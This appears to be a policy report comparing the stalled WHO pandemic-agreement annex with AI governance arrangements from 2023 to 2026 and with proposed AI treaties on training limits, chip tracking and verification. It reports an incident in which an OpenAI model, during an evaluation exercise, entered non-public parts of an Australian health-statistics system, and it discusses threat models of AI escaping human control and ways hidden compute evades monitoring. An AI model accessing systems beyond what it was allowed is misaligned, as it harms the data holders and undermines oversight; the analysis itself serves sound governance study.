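The group missed the deadline. Governments said on 1 May 2026 that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and three weeks later the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals under discussion in July, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ on who would hold the samples and data, the conditions for sharing them, and when a company's duty to share benefits would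 begin. More than 80 countries want complete standard contracts. The alternative is an annex that sets minimum requirements and leaves the WHO to negotiate with each company.

Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries*, report that developing countries insist on contracts signed at the moment of access. They have good reason to, because a country cannot take back a sample once it has shared it, and a promise of vaccines is worth most to a poor country when rich countries want every dose.

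Requiring companies to share benefits in return for pathogen samples may give the countries that supply the samples little leverage. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that companies can usually get a pathogen elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus has reached twenty countries and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing samples to companies without a contract. The chance that all twenty refuse is only about 12 per cent, and a company needs just one source. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, has sought access to samples through bilateral health agreements with African governments. Love proposes attaching the duty to share benefits to the approval and sale of pandemic products, where governments have power over manufacturers. Nobody would then need to trace which sample a company had used, but the governments of rich countries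 would have to enforce the duty during an emergency.

A September meeting made progress but reached no consensus. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) lists open questions, including which pathogens count as having pandemic potential and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own arrangement. After another round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target.

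Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026) confirms that the agreement cannot take effect without the annex. Governments cannot sign it until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and then 60 of them must ratify it. The WHO's tobacco convention needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029 at best. Its chapters on prevention, health workers and supply chains are finished, and few governments object to them, but they cannot take effect without the annex either. Dividing the text helped governments adopt the agreement, which meets half of the conclusion test, but no state has yet joined. The other three tests cannot be applied until the treaty is in force.

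The WHO's members also covered some of the same subjects by a simpler route. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, to create a new level of alert for pandemics. The United States rejected the amendments, which took effect in September 2025 for every member that had not done so. The amendments contain weaker promises about sharing vaccines than the annex would, which is one reason governments could agree on them sooner.

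Governments could still open the Pandemic Agreement for signature without the annex. Supporters of modular agreements would recommend this, since the finished chapters could then take effect. But developing countries would lose their main leverage for securing a binding share of vaccines, and the Biological Weapons Convention gives them a reason to refuse. Its members brought the ban into force in 1975, left verification for later, and are still negotiating verification today.

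## AI rules and agreements, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments tried most of the forms of agreement on AI that they had earlier used for the sea, the atmosphere and weapons. The European Union passed a single law covering most uses of AI, and the Council of Europe wrote a framework convention. Elsewhere, governments set up summits, expert panels and voluntary commitments, and the United States and China agreed to talk and to warn each other of serious incidents. All of these are new, and several have mostly not been put into practice.

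### The EU's single law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the only comprehensive package on AI. As EU law, it binds all 27 member states without separate ratification, and a state could withdraw from it only by leaving the EU.

The EU's AI Act combines rules that could have been separate laws. It bans some uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices, must assess the risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must document them. If training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also test it for serious dangers and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

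The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models because ChatGPT did not yet exist. Negotiators added one late, and in November 2023 objections to it from France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the whole law from passing.

The high-risk duties caused the next difficulty because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late and some governments had not appointed enforcement authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real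 people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This ban is now in effect, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
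| High-risk duties for AI in already regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on nudification apps | None | December 2026 |

The largest chapter of the EU AI Act, on high-risk systems, was not ready on time. Each chapter has its own starting date, so lawmakers could delay the high-risk duties without delaying the bans or the rules on models. The Pandemic Agreement lacks this feature, and its finished chapters cannot take effect until its missing annex is done. An opponent of packages could still call the AI Act brittle because lawmakers had to reopen the text, but they completed the change in about eight months, roughly as fast as the parties to the ozone treaty adjust their timetables.

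The EU could reopen its package because it has a standing parliament and its governments can outvote one another. A conference of 190 states cannot do the same. Reopening a package is also risky. Lawmakers added a ban this time, but another majority could remove a provision next time. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned that waiting would have been cheaper, so they may take the December 2027 date less seriously.

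The Commission can make smaller changes without a new law. It can alter the 10^25 threshold, for example, and the change stands unless the Parliament or the member governments object. This resembles the ozone adjustment procedure, although the Commission has to keep up with a technology that changes much faster than refrigerants did.

The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU, whether or not their governments approve. It has much less power over models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories.

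### The Council of Europe's framework convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed within seven months. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members, but it received none in its first year. The Council's cybercrime convention had the same threshold and took almost three years to take effect.

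Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party may either apply the same duties or take other suitable measures. Governments may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. These concessions made it easier for the United States to sign, but the companies and armies that build the most powerful systems may face no new duties. The Biden administration signed the convention, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in such international rules.

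The convention came without protocols, but its parties will hold a regular conference where they could write some. Amending the main text will be slow, because every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect.

### Summits and safety institutes

Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks, and most of them later did. The Paris summit of February 2025 had "action" in its title instead of "safety", and the United States and Britain refused to sign its statement. The New Delhi summit a year later had "impact" in its title. The United States, Britain and China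 all endorsed its declaration, which concentrated on access to AI and its benefits.

The summit series has survived the refusal of two of its most important participants, but partly by giving up its original subject. States that meet without fixed rules can change direction quickly, and they are not obliged to return to the promises of an earlier summit.

Britain and the United States created the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, in 2023. In November 2024 ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

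The new name describes the work fairly, since members had been running joint tests of models to find out why their results differed. It also allowed an American government that dislikes the phrase "AI safety" to remain a member. A treaty with safety in its founding principles would have been harder to adjust in this way. But studying measurement has not brought the network closer to deciding what should happen when a model fails a test.

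### The UN bodies and China's rival organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and produce an annual summary of the evidence without recommending policies. The dialogue brings governments, companies and civil society together, with its first meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

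China announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. It would be based in Shanghai, be open to any sovereign state, and aim to widen access to AI in countries that lack it. In June 2026 it still had no charter, secretariat or budget. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* examines how it would fit among the existing bodies.

The paper calls WAICO a case of competitive regime creation, the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's term for when states build new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. To test the idea, it codes 15 AI instruments and institutions by how they admit members, what they emphasise, and how many of five features they have: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

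Only four of the 15 score 4 or 5: the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe convention, the OECD's AI principles and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies. All four restrict who can join. Another four are open to every state, and none scores above 3. China's proposals, the African Union's strategy and the UN bodies all give full weight to closing the gap between rich and poor countries, but none of the eight Western-led cases does. A poor country can therefore join the bodies that give its problem the most weight, but these have little means of acting on it.

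The scores depend on the judgement of a few researchers, most of them at a university in Beijing, and they compare WAICO's founding announcement with negotiated legal texts. It is easy to promise openness in an announcement. But the finding about institutional machinery does not require judging intentions, because whether a body has a secretariat is a matter of fact.

If WAICO develops as planned, the field could move towards the conflictive fragmentation that Biermann and colleagues describe. The UN bodies reduce that danger somewhat because both camps still meet there.

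### The White House and the companies

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. That October an executive order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

The Trump administration has since also turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the president and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors would presumably apply, are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the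 companies must hire the auditors.

The accord covers companies that account for much of the world's most advanced AI, which no treaty has done. But it has no foreign parties, and a company that broke its commitments would not be breaking the law. The next administration could drop the accord as easily as this one dropped the reporting requirement.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

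American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two sides' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi approved a continuing dialogue and an incident channel later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

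*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are almost identical. Each promises an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a bilateral channel for incidents. The main difference is that the White House writes "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use its term. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, while the Trump administration applies its term to all AI. A channel for "SI incidents" could therefore cover very different events depending on who reads the text.

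Neither the United States nor China has published a definition of an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would require a warning, or how either side should respond to one. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning from a rival is most useful when the rival has no reason to lie and the receiver knows what kind of event it describes. Either side could also have lied over the Cold War hotline, but both knew what a nuclear launch was.

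Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's public summary did not list these subjects. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides had also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This memorandum may prove more useful in an emergency than a channel with no definitions.

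Both governments had set the next exchange for November, and Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer, because an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is also "involved". Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

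It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the promised dialogue. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date. A week later, a caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026) in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, described the dialogue as due that month. Press accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention no separate session of officials. Since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, the two governments may regard the promise as kept. Abiri wants the talks to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, a far harder subject than any that either government has accepted so far.

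The arrangement's text is modular, and that design did fairly well in its first test. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese firms rent. On the same day a Chinese spokeswoman, asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (China News Service, 2026). The leaders still discussed AI. The incident channel would probably not exist if it had depended on a deal over chips.

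Excluding chips also removed the concession China wants most, so the United States had little to offer in return for commitments China would find hard to accept, such as inspections. The bargaining models would predict a thin agreement under these conditions, and the two governments reached one.

In practice the dialogue still depends on trade relations. It began inside the trade consultations, and the American official in charge of it also negotiates tariffs. The current trade truce expires in January 2027, and Trump and Xi will probably decide its fate when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue may lose its meeting place and its negotiators, even though no document links the two.

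### Who belongs to what

| Arrangement | United States | China | EU | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only companies selling in the EU | Only companies selling in the EU | All members | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed | No | Signed | On states that ratify, once in force |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
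| Network of institutes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against the panel's members | Yes | Yes | No |
| White House accord | Companies | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The United States and China, which lead in AI, have no binding AI agreement in common. They share only declarations, discussions and a communication channel with no published rules.

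Geith and colleagues (2025) found that the institutions in the AI regime complex differ little in function. Many of them issue principles or assess evidence. Despite this overlap, three functions that governments took on for nuclear or chemical weapons are missing or nearly missing for AI.

No international agreement limits how capable an AI system may be or how much computing power developers may use to build it. The EU's bans are binding, but they apply to particular uses. In a speech on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations that sought to control or suppress the technology, so a limit that needs American consent is unlikely soon.

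No institution verifies one state's conduct on behalf of the others. The EU can demand information about models sold on its market and evaluate them. The institutes in the international network rely largely on companies' cooperation, and none can enter a foreign site as chemical weapons inspectors can.

Emergency response is the least developed of the three. The United States and China could use their channel to send a warning, but no institution is responsible for organising the response. Governments also have to learn about an incident before they can report it. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical ones to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. Neither requirement was designed to supply information for the American–Chinese channel.

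A channel between the United States and China would also miss many victims. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a system that publishes Australian health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is not part of the American–Chinese arrangement, and no agreement sets out how the United States should have informed Australia.

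These functions are missing partly because each requires a government to accept a burden or allow outside scrutiny, while declarations require neither. Three years of separate agreements have not produced them, which is what supporters of packages would expect. A package might not have done better, though, because the United States and China might have refused one.

### What the four tests can show so far

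The narrow arrangements were concluded much faster than the AI Act. Bessent proposed the incident channel on a Sunday and the leaders announced it within the week, whereas the Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The comparison is uneven, because agreeing to the channel required no one to change anything. The Act imposes real duties, but the two leading states did not consent to them and could press the EU to weaken them.

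Only the EU has a strong record on adaptation, because only the EU has detailed rules to adapt. The summits and the network of institutes have changed their purposes easily, which helps them keep members. But dropping a subject when politics changes does not amount to keeping pace with the technology.

Most of the evidence on whether AI rules and agreements survive comes from one event, the change of American government in 2025. The executive order on reporting training runs ended at once. The institute and the network survived with new names and narrower purposes, and the summits continued, though the United States did not sign in Paris. No deal linked to an AI agreement has yet ended, so the trade truce would be the first if it ends in January.

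The effects of these rules and agreements are the hardest part to judge. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems will not apply for another year. An incident channel may be most useful in ways that stay secret, or may never be used. The White House accord should yield evidence sooner, since by early 2027 it should be clear which companies have hired auditors and whether the auditors can publish their findings.

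## Proposed designs for AI safety institutions

Researchers have proposed many ways to fill the gaps that governments have left in training limits, verification and emergency response. In *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions, from panels that assess evidence to agencies that enforce rules. They left open whether AI would need a body that combines several functions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does by promoting civilian nuclear technology and checking that states do not divert it to weapons. Later proposals differ mainly on that question.

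### A halt whose parts need one another

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has drafted one of the most demanding packages. Its researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably escape human control if developers built it with today's methods, and that human extinction could follow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. The draft has four parts:

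- Training limits: nobody may use more than 10^24 calculations to train a system, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring.
- Chip controls: any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Governments locate existing chips and track new ones.
- Research limits: members ban research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify.
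- Enforcement: members deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, impose sanctions, and disrupt a dangerous project if nothing else works.

Scher and colleagues defend each part by explaining how the others would fail without it. The two governments distrust each other, so a training limit needs inspectors. Inspectors can check only chips whose location they know, so governments must find the existing chips. A voluntary declaration would not be enough, because each government would assume the other was hiding chips. Tracking new chips keeps any hidden stock from growing.

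The training limit also depends on the research ban, because the computing power required to train a system of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable systems every year. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit at the same rate. It would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 in a little over four years, and 10^22 is the level below which the draft lets anyone train without supervision. Sometimes a single idea speeds up this decline. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress.

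A similar argument supports wide membership. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

These links are convincing for a halt that lasts decades. A one-year pause could tolerate a threefold drift, and it would not need the research ban, which is the hardest part to accept and to check. MIRI researchers expect verification to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors can interview them. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that AI will automate much of this research, which would make interviews less revealing.

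*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book on the same danger and turns similar ideas into treaty articles. It notes that separate treaties would probably cover different parts in practice, as happened with nuclear weapons. The parts would still depend on one another, so the proposal would work as a package even if no single treaty contained them all.

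The annotated treaty is also designed to be updated faster than earlier packages. The director of a new agency could change the training threshold at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it, by majority vote if members could not reach consensus within 24 hours. This is far quicker than an ozone adjustment. However, the United States rejected the seabed mining rules in 1982 partly because other states could change them without its consent, and it would have far more at stake in an AI treaty. The version by Scher and colleagues starts with a council of only the United States and China, which prevents either from being outvoted but lets each block a change.

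### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Many other proposals borrow from nuclear governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. They include "Chips for Peace", O'Keefe's 2024 plan in which member countries regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restrict chip supplies to nonmembers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Belfield's plan for four interlocking institutions: national rules based on computing power, an agency like the IAEA, a chips agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of allies to build frontier AI.

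These plans offer countries something in return for inspections, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. But Hatz also discusses the Baruch Plan, the American proposal in the late 1940s to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China could see a US-led partnership of allies the same way. MIRI's halt would have the opposite effect, since the leading country would stop while others caught up to the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead, so it might be harder to persuade than China.

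The international proposals also all depend on inspection tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and mathematical proofs of what a training run did, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from misuse, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. The proposals cover the first task most fully, but the search for hidden chips would fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

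Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. MIRI's proposed limit for unmonitored chips is 16, more than 600 times lower. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI has located facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could find more, but at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

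This weakness is also an argument for a package. If members tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, instead of indefinitely.

### Strengthening what exists

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Klein and Patrick argue that no single body could do everything AI governance requires. They identify four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits, and protecting collective security. Each function needs different members. Almost every country should have a say in sharing benefits, while a few countries with advanced AI might have to settle security rules among themselves. Companies need to take part in setting technical standards.

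Separate institutions can work on all four functions at once and start without a treaty. Klein and Patrick expected progress to come first through declarations and other non-binding agreements, and it mostly has. They also warned that such a system could leave gaps and let rivals build competing bodies. Both have since happened, as the verification function is missing and China plans its own AI organisation.

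Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue more directly against an IAEA for AI, because AI has no equivalent of uranium that inspectors can guard, governments disagree about which harms matter, and large companies would have strong reasons to capture a central regulator. The IAEA opened in 1957 and gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Roberts and colleagues recommend giving existing bodies common goals, better ways to share information, and procedures for settling conflicts. They suggest that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could supply expert advice, ideally at the request of the more representative G20.

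Their point about uranium is only partly right, because advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers. Their argument that work can continue in one forum when another stalls is stronger, because this has happened since 2024. However, their precedent is climate governance, and the Paris Agreement has survived the American departure but has not yet brought global emissions down.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that overlapping institutions describe the governance of commercial AI fairly well but not that of strategic AI, where opposed security blocs have incompatible goals. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 shows that rival blocs can share at least a small arrangement. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by mostly Chinese contributors with a co-leader from Cambridge, treats fragmentation itself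 as the problem and calls for a framework centred on the United Nations. It also criticises export controls, which the American-led plans rely on.

### The 2020 predictions

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues compared a central AI institution with scattered ones, and six years of evidence now allow a partial check of their predictions. They expected fragmentation to persist, and it has. They also expected scattered bodies to duplicate work, and existing AI institutions do overlap heavily in function.

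Of the arguments Cihon and colleagues made, the one that has held up best is that agreements face a dilemma between wide membership and strict duties. The EU's rules are demanding but bind only its own members and companies that sell there, while rival states have joined the summit declarations, which require nothing of them. No arrangement has both wide membership and strict duties. Cihon and colleagues also expected the leading states to resist global regulation, as the United States has done.

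The evidence on whether centralised regimes are slow and brittle is mixed. The AI Act was slow to agree, which fits the concern about broad packages. Lawmakers then amended it quickly, which is evidence against the warning that a central regime "might break before it bends", but they had the help of a parliament, which no treaty body has. The claim that a central AI body would have more power cannot be checked yet because no such body exists. That claim was based partly on trade, where environmental negotiators have avoided some measures for fear of breaching WTO rules.

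They noted that campaigners were threatening to forum shop by taking autonomous weapons out of the conventional weapons talks, as others had done with landmines. Autonomous weapons are still discussed in those talks. They also held that successful forum shopping depends on power, and, consistent with this, states with more resources have been quicker to create new venues. Most of these predictions were about what could happen under certain conditions, so their success is only modest evidence for the theory behind them.

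### Starting with a framework

Several authors seek a compromise between the two camps. Cihon and colleagues themselves suggested a modular framework organisation in which a sufficient number of states could adopt each agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such ideas, including a Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges by Cass-Beggs and others. The paper recommends a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit developers above a threshold of computing power and could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. This would turn the institutes, which now compare measurement methods, into regulators.

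*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes a founding agreement limited to preventing a global catastrophe caused by AI. The text would leave out human rights and other values on which governments differ. It would set up monitoring of the most advanced AI development, basic safety requirements and a crisis response. Members could later add optional protocols on other subjects. Companies would take part alongside governments.

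Bayer's narrow goal would probably make the treaty easier to conclude than the Council of Europe's convention, which rests on human rights. But governments would have a veto over the basic standards, and vetoes have stalled the protocol on autonomous weapons for years. For control, the proposal relies on a register of the interfaces through which other software connects to powerful models. But developers can use a model inside their own laboratories without a public interface, and some of the most serious risks arise there.

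MIRI's researchers also describe a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. They disagree with Bayer about where it should end, because they consider the early stages insufficient. Both sides could support those stages without settling that disagreement if states would find the early agreements worthwhile anyway.

### A worked design

The design below is an inference from evidence on other technologies, and no government has proposed it. It covers six subjects: incident alerts, evaluation standards, training limits, verification, access to benefits, and military use. For each pair, the table addresses how cooperation on one affects the other, whether states could enforce one without the other, and who would probably veto a joint agreement.

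| Pair | Effect on each other | Enforceable apart? | Likely veto | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, evaluation | Help: shared tests clarify what counts as an incident | Yes | Developers, through their governments | Separate |
| Alerts, limits | Help, unless a warning can lead to a tighter limit | Yes | United States, China | Separate |
| Alerts, verification | Help, unless a warning brings inspectors | Yes | United States, China | Separate |
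| Alerts, benefits | Little | Yes | None obvious | Separate |
| Alerts, military use | Help: a warning can prevent mistaken retaliation | Yes | Armed forces | Separate |
| Evaluation, limits | Help: tests show where a limit should be | Yes, if limits count computing power | United States | Separate at first |
| Evaluation, verification | Mixed: inspectors need tests, but access can expose secrets | Yes | Developers, intelligence agencies | Separate |
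| Evaluation, benefits | Help: importers can check what they buy | Yes | None obvious | Separate |
| Evaluation, military use | Harm: results can reveal military abilities | Yes | Armed forces | Separate; omit secret tests |
| Limits, verification | Help | No | United States, China | Together |
| Limits, benefits | Harm: exported chips make limits easier to break | Not for chips | Chip exporters; countries without chips | Together for chips |
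| Limits, military use | Harm: a military exemption is a way round the limit | Not for training | Armed forces | Together for training |
| Verification, benefits | Help: access to chips rewards inspection | Yes, with weaker incentives | Chip exporters | Together for chips |
| Verification, military use | Harm: inspections can expose secrets | Not for training | Armed forces | Together for training |
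| Benefits, military use | Harm: armies can use civilian chips | Not for chips | Armed forces, chip importers | Together for chips |

Two of the six subjects have to be divided. Access to chips belongs under the limits, but help with medical tools, training courses or testing skills does not. Military data centres also belong under the limits, because a system trained for an army can be as dangerous as a civilian one. Rules on what commanders may let AI decide can be agreed separately, as the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was.

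This leaves a small package covering training limits, inspections and access to computing power, with separate agreements on everything else. The package has the features that favour linkage in the bargaining models. Its parts can harm one another, parties would be tempted to break a training limit agreed on its own, and access to chips can be offered as a concession and later withdrawn.

Alerts should stay outside the package because a government that expects its warning to bring inspectors or a tighter limit has a reason to keep quiet. An alert agreement could promise that nobody will use a warning as evidence of a breach. The United States and China are already treating alerts and tests as matters they can pursue without agreeing on a limit.

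Settling these subjects first would use up little bargaining leverage, because neither side would concede much for them in a later bargain. But if the United States relaxed its chip export controls in a trade deal, it would have less to offer in exchange for inspections.

The package could have few members, but it would need those that control the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that three firms make the necessary memory, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the advanced processors. China would not accept Taiwan as a state party. The WTO admitted Taiwan as a separate customs territory, and an AI agreement might need a similar arrangement.

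### When a major power leaves

If the United States or China withdrew, the training limit would probably end for both, since neither would stay bound while its main rival trained freely. The agreements on alerts, tests and battlefield decisions would be more likely to survive, as New START survived the end of the INF Treaty, but only if the governments had kept them out of the dispute. Using different officials and meeting places for each agreement would help. At present, the American official who negotiates tariffs also leads the AI dialogue.

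The form of the benefits also matters, because a country that leaves can keep the chips it has already received, much as Russia kept the gains from Ukraine's disarmament. Members could instead offer computing time in monitored data centres and stop it on the day of a breach. The receiving country would fear being cut off for other reasons, so it would probably want an independent body to confirm the breach before its access was stopped.

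Finke recommends a fixed initial period for an AI limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Together, these would give governments a lawful way to leave and a reason to wait until they can use it. The proposed four months' notice would also give the remaining members time to prepare, provided inspections continued until the withdrawal took effect.

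### When capabilities jump

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint would be rational for both the United States and China. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower and finds that cooperation is possible if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Even then, a race in which neither holds back remains a stable outcome.

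In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time, down to 5.74 months after two years. Monitoring stops being worth its cost once this time falls below 6.89 months, 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the direction of these effects matters more than the dates. But Gan points out that one prominent plan, by the AI Futures Project, would have the two countries pause for five years.

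This creates a problem for the worked design. If members reward compliance by supplying new chips, computing power grows faster and the time for responding to a breach shrinks sooner. Rewarding compliance with computing time on existing machines avoids this, and a cap on chip production, which some proposals include, would slow the growth.

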